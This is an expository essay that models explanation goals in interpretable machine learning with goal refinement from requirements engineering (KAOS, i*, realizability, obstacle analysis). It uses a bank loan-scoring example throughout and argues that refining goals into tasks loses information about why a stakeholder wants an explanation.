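# Goal refinement from requirements engineering as a model of explanation goals in machine learning, and what refinement loses

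## Background: goals, tasks and the gap between them

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering in which practitioners work out what a proposed system should achieve, and for whom, before anyone writes the program. They start with a goal, which is a statement of something that the system, including the people in it, should achieve or maintain. In a process called refinement, they replace the goal with more specific subgoals, and continue until each is small enough for one person, device or program to handle.

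Research on interpretable machine learning, which tries to help people understand what a trained model does, has a similar hierarchy. At the top is a domain goal, something a person wants in their own field of activity, such as contesting a loan refusal. Below it is an explanation goal, such as understanding why the bank refused the loan. Further down is an interpretability task, something specific that somebody does with information about the model, such as checking whether it gives lower scores to older applicants. An explanation method supplies that information. The similarity suggests that refinement could model how the top of this hierarchy connects to the bottom.

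### A bank, its model and four stakeholders

A bank might use a machine-learning model to score loan applications. The model takes an applicant's age, income, debts and repayment history and returns a score. A score below a cut-off is a recommendation to refuse, which a loan officer can follow or override.

Four people want an explanation of this model, and *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes versions of all four. The loan officer wants to check that a recommendation is justified before acting on it. The refused applicant wants to know the main reasons for the refusal and what she could do to reverse it. The regulator wants to know whether the system as a whole complies with the law. The developer wants to know where the model is more and less confident, so as to improve it.

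Arya and colleagues, whose paper accompanies an IBM toolkit of explanation methods, assign these people different tools. In their example, the loan officer looks at past applicants who resemble the current one and got the same result. The refused applicant gets an explanation in terms of his own profile. A bank executive, who cares about the model's overall behaviour much as a regulator would, gets a second, simpler model that approximates the first. Users' needs also differ outside lending. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) covers a fraud-detection system with three groups of users whose needs partly compete. Compliance officers must be able to reconstruct any blocking decision after the fact, analysts need something readable that helps them override a decision faster, and data scientists need to trace clusters of false alarms.

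Explanation methods produce modest outputs compared with these wants. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives a loan example of each. The attribution is that the applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection, and the counterfactual is that the bank would have approved the application if the applicant had been 50 or younger. Two common attribution methods are LIME, which approximates the complex model near the input with a simple one and uses the simple model's weights, and SHAP, which divides the prediction among the inputs. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) points out that SHAP's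 contributions add up to the prediction, unlike LIME's. Neither an attribution nor a counterfactual includes the reason someone wanted the explanation.

Under Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, a consumer whose creditworthiness a lender assesses by automated processing of personal data is entitled to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision. Górski argues that a purely technical explanation turns this right into a "regulatory fiction", and that the bank should also owe a legal justification. This is one of several readings of the directive, but the complaint behind it doesn't depend on the reading, because a bank can give an applicant a correct list of weights and leave her no better able to do anything about her refusal.

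### Why analysts ask "why" and "how"

Requirements engineers have long dealt with software that performs its specified tasks but doesn't achieve its purpose. *Building Formal Requirements Models for Reliable Software* (van Lamsweerde, 2001) cites a survey of more than 8,000 projects at 350 US companies. Only 16% of the projects counted as successes, and half of the managers named poor requirements as a major source of failure. The figures date from the mid-1990s and rest on managers' own judgement, so they are better evidence of the field's concerns than of why the projects failed.

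The field responded by writing down a system's purpose along with its function. In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, a survey of the subject, van Lamsweerde cites a 1977 paper by Ross and Schoman, who held that a requirements definition "must say why a system is needed". Van Lamsweerde also describes how analysts find unstated goals. They ask how the system will achieve a known goal or requirement, which yields subgoals, or why anybody wants it, which yields a higher-level goal.

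Yu's *Towards Modelling and Reasoning Support for Early-Phase Requirements Engineering* illustrates the second question with a program that schedules meetings. An ordinary requirements document says that the program should find a date on which most participants can attend. Yu would first ask why anyone needs to schedule meetings ahead of time, whose interests the program serves, whether confirmation by computer is enough, and whether important participants get different treatment. An analyst at the bank could similarly ask why the refusal letter should include a chart of feature weights. The immediate goal is for the applicant to know what counted against her. That knowledge may be meant to help her dispute the decision or apply again with a better chance, and the chart alone does not show which.

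Asking why a requirement exists has no natural stopping point. Jackson and Zave's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995) illustrates this with a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The requirement could be about the turnstile, about admitting and excluding visitors, or about the zoo's profitability. If it is about profit, the programmers might legitimately recommend selling the zoo and redeveloping the land. Jackson and Zave propose fixing in advance which events in the world the requirement is about.

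### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

The turnstile example also illustrates the difference between three kinds of statement that software engineers had tended to conflate. Zave recalls that she and Michael Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had separated the three. Their framework, which they set out in full in 1997, became the standard one.

A *requirement* is a statement about the world that the customer wants to be true. At the zoo, one requirement is that entries never exceed payments. A *specification* states what the machine does at its boundary with the world, and it may mention only events that the machine can detect or cause. The turnstile's computer can detect a coin in the slot and a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. It cannot detect a person entering or make anybody pay, so a programmer cannot implement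 the requirement directly.

Three facts about the turnstile close the gap: each entry requires its own push, a locked barrier does not move, and pushes are at least 760 milliseconds apart. The programmer can therefore work from an instruction to lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds whenever the number of pushes reaches the number of coins, and to keep it locked until another coin arrives. Entries then never exceed pushes and pushes never exceed coins, so the requirement holds, although the instruction does not refer to anyone entering the zoo.

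Facts of this kind are *domain assumptions*: statements about the world, including its people, that the argument relies on and the software cannot enforce. Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, gives the usual formula,

K, S ⊢ R

where K is the set of domain assumptions, S the specification and R the set of requirements. The formula says that R follows from K and S together (logicians, as it happens, call the symbol ⊢ a turnstile). It does not say that R follows from S.

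Jackson and Zave had in mind properties that hold whatever the machine does, such as the mechanics of the barrier. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde distinguishes these from expectations, which prescribe what people or devices should do but which the software cannot enforce. In his example of a car with an automatic handbrake, the software can release the brake when the engine speeds up, but it cannot make a driver who wants to set off press the accelerator. The term "domain assumption", taken broadly, covers both.

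A correct program can still fail when a domain assumption is false. Van Lamsweerde cites a serious incident that followed an Airbus A320's landing at Warsaw on a rainy day. The incident may have come from an assumption in the braking logic that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. That assumption is false when a plane aquaplanes, because the plane moves while its wheels do not turn.

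Suppose the bank's requirement is that a refused applicant can find any grounds they have to contest the refusal. The specification might be that the program prints, with each refusal, a chart of the five inputs that lowered the score most. To show that this specification meets the requirement, the analyst has to assume that the printed weights match what the model did, that the applicant reads the chart and takes from it no more than it supports, and that something on the chart would count as a ground in law. An engineer can test the first assumption. The other two concern the applicant and the law, and whether the requirement is met depends mostly on them.

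Leaving the assumption about reading the chart unstated is risky. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), survey participants saw a feature-importance chart for a fictional applicant, Emily, whose score of 36 had led the system to decline her application for a higher credit limit. After two such samples, they took a quiz about new applicants in which they had to judge whether the chart gave them enough information to answer questions about the result. Judging the limits of a chart is a different skill from finding its longest bar, and the bank's specification relies on that skill without stating it.

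### KAOS and i*

KAOS ("knowledge acquisition in automated specification") is a method for modelling a system's goals and refining them into requirements on software and expectations of people. It began with Dardenne, Fickas and van Lamsweerde (1991), in *Goal-directed concept acquisition in requirements elicitation*. They observed that the concepts an analyst needs at the start, such as goals and the agents responsible for them, usually disappear from the final formal specification, and they proposed using the goals to guide the work. KAOS belongs to the formal strand of the field, in which the analyst seeks a complete, conflict-free set of requirements and shows that the goals follow from it. Van Lamsweerde reported in a 2004 keynote that a spin-off of his university had used KAOS in about 20 industrial projects, including air traffic control and hospital emergency support. Most of those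 projects did not use the formal analysis, and in several of them the analysts lacked a simple and precise way to reason about goals that a system satisfies only in part.

The i* framework comes from Eric Yu's 1995 doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto. The name refers to "distributed intentionality", the idea that the goals in an organisation belong to many different actors, who depend on one another to get what they want. Yu meant it for the early phase of a project, when people are still finding out whose interests are at stake. In the meeting example, the person who calls the meeting can have a program search for a date, but she still depends on the participants to turn up, and she loses if they do not. An i* model represents both that dependence and the resulting vulnerability. According to the University of Toronto, the framework became the basis of a goal modelling language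 in an international telecommunications standard, ITU-T Z.151, in 2008.

### Information loss

Jackson and Zave mention in passing a badly wired turnstile that sends the same electrical signal for a push as for a coin. Anyone standing at the gate could tell the two events apart, but the computer would detect only that one of them had happened, and no program could work out which.

A refinement loses information when two situations that differ at the higher level receive the same description at the lower level. The case of the refused applicant is an example.

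- Goal: contest the refusal. Task: find a change to the application that would have reversed the decision.
- Goal: get a loan next time. Task: find a change to the application that would have reversed the decision.

Suppose the answer is Górski's, that the model would have approved the same person at 50. This may be what an applicant needs if she wants to contest the refusal, since it suggests that the model discriminates by age. It is useless if she wants to reapply, because she cannot become younger. An answer telling her to cancel some credit cards would help her reapply but not contest the refusal. Both answers satisfy the task description, so someone who has only that description cannot tell which to look for.

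Some of this loss is harmless. The programmer of the turnstile does not need to know whether the zoo charges admission to make a profit or to limit crowds, and much of the point of refining a goal is to spare her that question. The loss matters when the missing information would change what counts as doing the task well.

It is also easy to overlook. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* lists, as a need of the credit officer, understanding the key features behind a decision in order to express a point of view and contest the decision, and cites European Union law of 2016. That year's data protection regulation gives the right to contest to the person affected by the decision, who is the applicant. The officer and the applicant may well both want to know the key features, but for different reasons. Once the need is written as "understand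 the key features", one person's reason can be attributed to the other without anyone noticing.

There is some evidence that the difference matters in practice. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) considers a regulator who can obtain only limited information about a lender's credit-scoring model. That information could describe the variables that best summarise the model on average, or those relevant to where the regulator's and lender's preferences differ, such as variables that indicate how repayment changes with the state of the economy. Providing either description could accurately be called "explaining the scoring model to the regulator". In the paper's empirical example, the second gave better outcomes for both regulator and lender.

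A goal tree can record that an explanation task sits under a stakeholder's goal. It is less clear whether the tree can also record why the task serves that goal, because the reason involves what the stakeholder already knows, what she means to do next, and what the law or the bank will let her do.

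## The hierarchy of goals and interpretability tasks in machine learning

Early papers on interpretability listed reasons for wanting it. Zachary Lipton, and separately Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, traced the need to a mismatch between a model's formal definition and its effects in the world. For example, a bank's developers might train a model only to predict repayment, although the bank also wants to lend fairly. Lipton listed benefits that people hope interpretability will provide, including trust, knowledge of causal relationships, models that transfer better to new settings, and fair and ethical decisions. The list doesn't show how anyone would use an explanation to get them.

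*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) arranges interpretability needs in three levels: long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks. Explanation methods come below the tasks, as ways of carrying them out. The researchers expected the typology to grow as machine learning spread to new fields.

### Goals, objectives and tasks

The two long-term goals are to understand the model (G1) and to build trust in it (G2). At the bottom are five tasks:

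- T1: assess whether a given prediction is reliable.
- T2: detect mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour.
- T3: understand the extent of the information the model uses.
- T4: understand how different factors influence the model's output.
- T5: understand the model's strengths and limitations.

T3 and T4 are easy to confuse. A doctor who wants to know everything a diagnostic model takes into account is doing T3. For T4, the doctor may need to know only the most important factors, but has to know how each one affects the result.

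Seven objectives lie between the goals and the tasks. The table gives the tasks that Suresh and colleagues mention for each objective, which are examples rather than a complete list. The last column gives the number of papers, out of 58, in which they found the objective.

| Objective | Tasks mentioned | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| O1: debug or improve a model | T1, T2, T5 | 21 |
| O2: ensure compliance with standards or regulations | T2, T4 | 17 |
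| O3: understand how to use the model's output in later actions | T1, T2, T5 | 13 |
| O4: justify or explain actions that the output influenced | T3 | 21 |
| O5: understand how one's data is being used | T3 | 6 |
| O6: learn about a domain | T4 | 10 |
| O7: contest a decision based on the output | T1, T2 | 7 |

Some of the objectives are domain goals, such as contesting a decision, while others are already explanation goals, such as understanding how one's data is being used.

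To build the typology, Suresh and colleagues extracted passages about users and their needs from papers on interpretability. They then read more widely, in law, critical theory, participatory research and the study of expertise, and used weekly discussions to sort the material into recurring groups. They credit this wider reading for O5 and O7, two objectives that earlier surveys had missed.

They tested the result by using it to code 58 papers about interpretability systems or their users. At least two of them coded each paper, and they discussed disagreements until they agreed. Every category appeared in more than one paper. A few needs did not fit, among them persuading the user, which they left out because it is a company's goal for the user rather than the user's own.

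The test supports the typology as a vocabulary, with some reservations. The people who devised the categories also applied them, and they excluded papers that presented a new method without discussing who would use it. Coding papers also could not show that a person who completes a task gets closer to the objective. Across the 58 papers, the coders recorded an objective 95 times and a task only 35 times, which suggests that researchers had written much more about what people want from explanations than about what people would do with them. Suresh and colleagues also noticed that researchers writing about O5 and O7 mostly argued for these needs on legal grounds and seldom offered methods for meeting them.

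### How the levels connect

One task can serve several objectives, and one objective can require several tasks. For example, detecting discriminatory behaviour helps a person contest a decision and helps a professional decide whether to act on a prediction, although the two may need to look for different kinds of discrimination. Tasks can also serve other tasks. Someone who wants to improve a model may learn its strengths and limitations (T5) by assessing the reliability of many individual predictions (T1).

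The long-term goals connect to the rest more loosely. Suresh and colleagues compare them to "substrates" that influence the lower levels, and they don't expect any method to meet them directly. People come to understand a model through repeated use. Trust may follow from that understanding, or from regulations and standards, without the person ever studying the model. (In i*, trust would be a softgoal.)

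This makes the top of the hierarchy an odd fit for some stakeholders. Suresh and colleagues write that objectives achieve the long-term goals over time. That is plausible for a developer, who understands a model better after months of debugging it. But if an analyst asked a refused applicant why she wants to contest the refusal, she would probably answer that she needs the loan or that the decision was unjust, not that she hopes to trust the model. She may well want to understand the model, but as a means of contesting the refusal, which reverses the order in the typology. Asking "why" about an objective, as a requirements engineer would, therefore does not always lead to one of the typology's long-term goals.

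Suresh and colleagues also separate a person's needs from their role and expertise. Earlier frameworks derived needs from role or expertise, treating debugging as a need of developers and education as a need of novices. Such categories can be too broad. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model, but they know different things and need different explanations. The categories can also hide shared needs, since a lawyer, a judge or an activist may want to contest a decision as much as the person it affects.

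The framework describes people by three kinds of knowledge rather than placing them on a scale from novice to expert: formal knowledge from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. A person may have each kind about machine learning, the field the data comes from, or the wider social setting. A loan applicant from a neighbourhood that lenders have historically refused to serve may know nothing about machine learning but a great deal about how lenders treat people like her. Suresh and colleagues would consider an explanation of her loan denial incomplete if it left out that history.

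The choice of method depends on both the stakeholder's objective and their knowledge. A counterfactual explanation is one way to carry out T2, but Suresh and colleagues doubt its value to a mortgage applicant who wants to contest a refusal. It tells her only that $3,000 more in income would have got her the loan, which puts the burden of change on her. A method that alerted her to possible discrimination would give her stronger evidence.

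### The bank's four stakeholders

Three of the four people in the loan example are easy to place in the hierarchy. The loan officer has to decide how much weight to give a recommendation (O3), so she needs to know whether this prediction is reliable and where the model tends to fail. She may also have to justify the outcome to the applicant (O4). Suresh and colleagues cite an interview in which the head of AI at a bank described this need. The regulator wants to ensure compliance (O2), so looks for discriminatory behaviour and checks how factors such as age affect the score. The developer wants to improve the model (O1), starting from its weaknesses.

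The refused applicant's objective is O7 if she wants to contest the refusal. If she wants to get a loan next time, it is probably O3, because Suresh and colleagues assign O3 to the applicant in Arya and colleagues' paper, who wants to improve his chances. The typology separates these two purposes, while the task "find a change to the application that would have reversed the decision" covers both.

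The hierarchy also puts the applicant who wants to reapply under the same objective as the loan officer, but the tasks mentioned for that objective suit the officer better. Knowing that the model is unreliable for people with short credit histories helps an officer decide whether to override it. The applicant needs to know which factors influenced her score and by how much. This is task T4, which Suresh and colleagues mention only for learning about a domain and for compliance. An analyst could link T4 to the applicant's objective, since the published links are only examples, but would need to know enough about lending to notice that the link was missing.

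### What later researchers kept and changed

The objectives have lasted better than the rest of the framework. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a similar list in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* to study whether people with different objectives need different qualities in an explanation. They asked 35 experts to rate the importance of 12 qualities in up to six contexts of use, such as supporting a decision or auditing a model. Each expert considered one of five applications, including loans, hiring and medical diagnosis.

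The ratings varied with the context of use. Completeness, or whether the explanation covers everything the model uses, scored 4.37 out of 5 for auditing and 3.11 for decision support. A regulator auditing a bank's model and a loan officer using it would therefore want different explanations. The researchers found no significant effect of the application, but with only about seven experts for each one, they could easily have missed it. The ratings are also only opinions about what would help.

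Liao and colleagues made two changes to the list. They treated understanding data usage as part of a broader context, adapting one's control over the system. They also left out contesting a decision, because they were studying people's immediate interactions with a system and contesting comes later. This limit is reasonable for a survey, but it removes the objective for which Suresh and colleagues had already found few methods.

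In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan (2023) kept all seven objectives as common goals. They suggested that large language models, which generate text and can do many different tasks, would add the goals of generating ideas for applications, adapting a model, writing prompts and discovering risky behaviour. A person choosing a model for a new product has no single prediction to assess, so T1 would have to change too.

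Many later researchers went back to sorting needs by role. In *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), clinicians require a technical view of how each feature contributed, while patients require accessible language that won't alarm them. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) lists a primary goal for each type of stakeholder. Roles are convenient because a designer usually knows who will read an explanation but seldom knows why. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026), however, still treats people's explanatory goals and their background knowledge as distinct sources of variation.

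### Understanding as a step on the way

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, put understanding at a different place in the hierarchy. They reviewed more than 100 publications that connect explanations to something stakeholders want, such as fairness, safety or usability, and found that most of these publications only assert the connection. They sort stakeholders into five classes: users (such as loan officers), affected parties (such as loan applicants), developers, regulators, and deployers, who decide where to use a system.

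The model is a chain with four parts. An explanation method provides information, the information helps a person understand the system, and this understanding affects whether she gets what she wants. Context can weaken or strengthen the last two links. A loan officer in a hurry may understand less from a chart than she would with an hour to spare, and an applicant is more likely to want a full understanding after a refusal than after an approval.

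Langer and colleagues also distinguish two ways a desire can be satisfied. A regulator who wants the bank's model to be fair gets "epistemic" satisfaction when she can judge whether it is fair, and "substantial" satisfaction when it is fair. An explanation can provide the first without the second, since finding out that a model discriminates does not stop it from discriminating. The first can even increase while the second decreases. A loan officer who learns where the model fails can better judge how far to trust it, and may trust it less.

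The chain helps work out why an explanation failed. Suppose the applicant gets a chart of feature weights and her complaint to the bank fails. The chart may have contained the wrong information, or she may have misread it. She may also have understood that her age counted against her, but the bank rejected her complaint anyway, in which case a better chart would not have helped. Langer and colleagues illustrate the model with hypothetical scenarios and do not test it, but experiments could test each link.

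The typology of Suresh and colleagues makes this kind of failure harder to see, because three of its five tasks begin with the word "understand". A bank can print the factors that influenced a score, but the applicant completes T4 only if she understands the printout. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for recording how an explanation is produced, similarly distinguishes the computation that extracts evidence about a model from the recipient's interpretation of that evidence. Zhong treats whether the recipient understands as an empirical question, which making the information visible does not settle.

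Langer and colleagues also allow for a human intermediary. If the loan officer explains the refusal to the applicant, the officer has to understand it first, so the whole chain occurs twice, once for each of them.

*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes another framework with three levels, but its levels are stages in producing an explanation. The algorithmic level draws on the model and on knowledge of the field. At the human-centred level, users question and refine the result. At the social level, a language model puts the explanation into words for non-experts.

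They illustrate the levels with three invented loan refusals and explanations written by GPT-4. In one, the applicant's credit score of 580 has a SHAP value of -0.35, and his income of $28,000 has a SHAP value of -0.25. GPT-4 turns these figures into a paragraph. When the applicant asks about a higher income, it replies that an income of around $50,000 might no longer count against him, and it offers to simulate a specific figure.

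This is easier to read than a list of SHAP values. But the framework sorts its levels by audience, so two members of the public with different purposes fall under the same level. Bello and colleagues hope that social explanations will let affected communities contest the role of AI in their lives, yet none of their three applicants asks how to contest a refusal. Bello and colleagues describe the framework as a conceptual foundation that still needs empirical validation.

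### When are the tasks enough?

Most links in the typology concern what is useful or necessary. Suresh and colleagues write that detecting discriminatory behaviour is probably necessary for contesting a decision, and that showing that a prediction is unreliable is likely to provide important evidence. They give no rule for when a set of tasks is enough for an objective.

Suppose the refused applicant completes both tasks mentioned for O7, showing that the model is unreliable for people like her and that it marks down older applicants. She could still fail to contest the refusal because a deadline has passed or nobody at the bank has the authority to reverse it. Another applicant might succeed after only one of the tasks, at a bank that reviews every refusal a customer raises a reasonable doubt about. The typology has the same entry for both applicants. Liao and Vaughan similarly write that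 reaching a goal may take information about the domain and the organisation as well as the model.

Starting from the methods, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the same gap between the technical objectives that methods address and the uses people have for those methods. They propose to close this gap by narrowing each use until someone can test whether a method helps. In their example, a data scientist wants to debug a model that detects objects in images. She narrows this goal to finding spurious correlations, and then to finding out whether the model relies on the presence of people to detect tennis rackets.

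That question can be answered, but the answer covers only part of the original goal. A data scientist who finds that the model does recognise rackets has ruled out one fault, and the model may have others. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the narrower uses together cover the broad one. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) describes the tasks, objectives and goals of Suresh and colleagues as levels that "contribute to each other", which is accurate but also does not specify how much contribution is enough.

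A refinement relation would supply the missing rule. An analyst who refines "contest the refusal" into subgoals must claim that meeting all of them is enough for the applicant to contest the refusal, given stated assumptions about the applicant, the bank and the law. Others can then test that claim by looking for a case where the subgoals and assumptions all hold but the applicant still cannot contest the refusal.

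## How KAOS refines a goal until one agent can carry it out

KAOS has a rule for when a set of subgoals is enough to meet the parent goal. Applying the rule strictly requires goals precise enough that anyone can tell whether a given course of events meets them, so KAOS lets analysts write goals as formulas. The formulas are optional. In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde says analysts use them only for the critical parts of a model and use diagrams and careful English for the rest.

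### Goals as sets of traces

A state of the system gives the value of every variable in the model at one moment. These variables might record whether the bank has refused a certain applicant and whether she has received a letter about it. A trace is one complete run of the system, written as a sequence of states. KAOS treats a goal as the set of traces it permits, and the system satisfies the goal if every trace it can produce is in that set.

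Analysts describe these sets in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic:

- ○P means that P holds in the next state.
- ◊P means that P holds now or in some later state. It can carry a deadline, as in ◊≤30 days P.
- P ⇒ Q means that Q holds in every state in which P holds.
- P ⇔ Q means that P and Q hold in exactly the same states.

One of van Lamsweerde's examples is a goal for an ambulance service:

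IncidentReported ⇒ ◊≤14 min AmbulanceOnScene

This permits any trace in which nobody reports an incident, and a trace in which the ambulance takes 13 minutes, but not one in which it takes 15. The bank could write Refused ⇒ ◊≤30 days LetterReceived. Both are goals to achieve something. Other goals maintain a condition, such as keeping a train below the speed limit of its stretch of track.

A set of traces does not show who wants the goal or why, although a KAOS model can record some of this in notes attached to the goal. Softgoals such as trust do not define a set of traces, and analysts use them to compare designs.

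### When the subgoals are enough

Suppose an analyst refines a goal G into subgoals SG1 to SGn, and Dom is the set of known domain properties. Van Lamsweerde calls the AND-refinement correct if it meets three conditions:

- Completeness: SG1, ..., SGn, Dom ⊨ G
- Consistency: SG1, ..., SGn, Dom ⊭ false
- Minimality: without any one of the subgoals, the others and Dom no longer entail G

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right holds in every trace where all the statements on its left hold. Dom is narrower than the domain assumptions in Jackson and Zave's framework, because it contains only facts that hold however the system behaves, while expectations of people are included among the subgoals.

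An incomplete refinement leaves out requirements, and one that isn't minimal creates unnecessary work. The subgoals must also be consistent, because contradictory statements entail everything. Suppose the bank's subgoals were to send every refused applicant her score and to keep all scores secret. No trace with a refusal could satisfy both, so the pair would count as complete for any goal about refused applicants.

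To test completeness, an analyst can look for a counterexample, which is a trace in which the subgoals and domain properties hold but the parent goal does not. Such a trace often suggests which subgoal is missing. Software can search for counterexamples up to a chosen length, but if it finds none, longer ones may still exist.

Alternatively, the analyst can use a refinement that somebody has already proved correct. Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996), in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, provided a library of these. A frequently used one is the milestone pattern, which refines

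C ⇒ ◊T

into

C ⇒ ◊M and M ⇒ ◊T

where C is the current condition, T the target and M a milestone on the way. The proof is short. Whenever C holds, M holds then or later. Whenever M holds, T holds then or later. So whenever C holds, T holds then or later, which is the parent goal. In a hospital, for example, C could be a dangerous pulse rate, M an alarm at the patient's bed and T a nurse's intervention. If the parent has a deadline, the times for the two stages must add up to no more than that deadline.

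Other patterns help analysts notice subgoals they have left out. In an example from van Lamsweerde's survey, the goal is for a train in one block of track to reach the next block eventually. Two subgoals are obvious: the signal eventually turns to "go", and a train with a "go" signal moves on to the next block. A pattern for refinement by cases shows that a third is necessary, that the train waits in its block until it moves on. Otherwise it could back out before the signal changed and might never reach the next block, even though both obvious subgoals held.

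An OR-refinement gives a goal several alternative AND-refinements, any one of which is enough to satisfy the goal. For example, a program that schedules meetings could find out when people are free by reading their electronic diaries or by asking them. Reading the diaries requires people to keep them up to date, while asking requires people to answer.

### When refinement stops

In KAOS, an agent is a person, device or program that has some choice about how it behaves. High-level goals usually need several agents to cooperate. Each round of refinement should produce subgoals that need fewer agents, and the analyst stops when a single agent can take responsibility for each remaining subgoal, or leaf. A leaf given to the software is called a requirement, while one given to a person or device in the environment is called an assumption in the KAOS papers of around 2000 and an expectation in later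 ones.

An agent should get only goals that it is able to ensure. Letier and van Lamsweerde (2002), in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, define this ability, which they call realizability. Each agent monitors some variables and controls others. Its behaviour is a rule that takes the history of those variables so far and determines which values the controlled ones may have next. A goal G is realizable by an agent ag if there is a rule for which

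RUN(ag) = HIST(G)

where RUN(ag) is the set of traces that the agent's rule allows and HIST(G) is the set of traces that the goal permits.

RUN(ag) must equal HIST(G) because, if it only had to be a subset, an agent could take on a goal about something it cannot observe, by behaving more restrictively than the goal requires. In Letier and van Lamsweerde's example, a controller has to switch on a mine's pump whenever the water is high but cannot measure the water. It could meet the goal by leaving the pump on permanently. Similarly, a bank's program could meet the goal of approving everyone who can afford a loan by approving everyone. Even with the equality requirement, the agent's actual behaviour may be stricter than any one of its goals requires, since it may have several to meet.

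Checking every possible rule would be impractical, so Letier and van Lamsweerde give five conditions that make a goal unrealizable. Most of the examples below are theirs.

| Condition | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of monitorability | The goal depends on something that the agent neither observes nor controls | A pump controller has to respond to the water level but receives only a sensor's signal |
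| Lack of controllability | The goal constrains something that the agent does not control | Dispatching software has to get an ambulance moving, but the crew drives it |
| Reference to the future | The agent would have to act now on the basis of what happens later | A gate has to be open whenever no train will cross in the next few minutes |
| External unachievability | Events outside the agent's control can make the goal impossible | No ambulance near the incident is free |
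| Unbounded achievement | The agent can put off the target forever | A bank has to explain each refusal "eventually" |

The bank's goal fails the last condition, even though the bank can send a letter, because the bank could keep putting it off until the next day without ever breaking the goal. Adding a deadline solves this. A goal can also refer to the future in a less obvious way. If a train's doors must be closed in every state in which the train moves, a controller that closes them only after detecting movement is one state too late. Many KAOS goals therefore use ○, which gives the agent one step to react.

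Letier and van Lamsweerde state as a theorem that a goal is unrealizable by an agent if and only if at least one of these conditions holds. An analyst who has ruled out all five can therefore stop refining. Otherwise, the analyst knows which condition to fix, and the paper catalogues tactics for each.

They apply the tactics to the London Ambulance Service's dispatching software. The goal is that after every urgent call, an available ambulance that can reach the scene within 11 minutes should set off within 3. The software cannot observe the incident or the ambulances, it cannot make a crew set off, and there may be no ambulance near enough. In the refinement, a control assistant therefore takes the call and fills in a form that the software can read. The software issues an order, and the ambulance crew carries it out. Other subgoals require an available ambulance within 11 minutes of every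 location and an accurate record of each ambulance's position and availability.

The software's requirement is then to respond to each form by dispatching an ambulance that, according to the records, is available and close enough. It can meet this requirement and still send a crew to the wrong street if the form is wrong. The control assistant is responsible for the form's accuracy, which is a separate leaf goal.

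### Reverse thrust on a runway

A shorter example from the same paper shows a complete refinement. Reverse thrust redirects engine power forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. The goal is for it to be available whenever the plane is moving along the runway. Names in the table are shortened, so "Reverse" means that the system has enabled reverse thrust.

| Statement | Formula | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
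| Runway goal | Moving ⇒ ○Reverse | Refined |
| Runway assumption | Moving ⇔ Turning | Assumption about the environment |
| Wheel goal | Turning ⇒ ○Reverse | Refined |
| Sensor goal | Turning ⇔ Pulse | Assigned to the wheel sensor |
| Autopilot goal | Pulse ⇒ ○Reverse | Assigned to the autopilot software |

The autopilot cannot realize the runway goal because it cannot observe whether the plane is moving along the runway. Letier and van Lamsweerde therefore replace it with a goal about whether the wheels are turning, and add the assumption that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. The autopilot cannot observe the wheels directly either, so the analyst repeats the step. A sensor sends a pulse when the wheels turn, and the autopilot enables reverse thrust when it receives the pulse.

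The leaves together entail the runway goal, and all of them are needed. If the plane is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning, so the sensor is sending a pulse, and the autopilot enables reverse thrust in the next state.

The refinement can be correct in this sense and still fail when the plane aquaplanes, as may have happened at Warsaw. The wheels do not turn, so the sensor correctly sends no pulse. The autopilot correctly does nothing, because its goal applies only when there is a pulse. The wheel goal also holds, because the wheels are not turning. But the runway goal fails, because the plane is moving without reverse thrust.

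The runway assumption is at fault, and the completeness proof doesn't help because it guarantees the runway goal only in traces where all the leaves hold.

### Looking for obstacles

KAOS includes a method for finding false assumptions before an accident does. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), define an obstacle O to a goal G by two conditions:

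- Obstruction: O, Dom ⊨ ¬G
- Consistency with the domain: O, Dom ⊭ false

In other words, the goal fails if the obstacle occurs, and nothing known about the world rules the obstacle out. The goal here can also be an assumption. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend looking for obstacles to the leaves, because it is easier to think of specific ways a specific statement could fail.

The runway goal depends on one part of the runway assumption, Moving ⇒ Turning. The analyst first negates this part, which gives the statement that at some time the plane is moving and its wheels are not turning. The analyst then asks what must be true for the wheels to turn. They must be out and not blocked, and the plane must not be aquaplaning. The failure of any of these conditions gives an obstacle: the plane is moving with its wheels up, with its wheels blocked, or while aquaplaning.

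A set of obstacles is complete if the goal must hold whenever none of them occurs. These three are complete only if the wheels of a plane moving on the runway always turn when they are out and unblocked and there is no aquaplaning. If the analyst does not know this to be true, there is a fourth candidate obstacle, that the wheels fail to turn for some other reason, and the analyst has to look for that reason.

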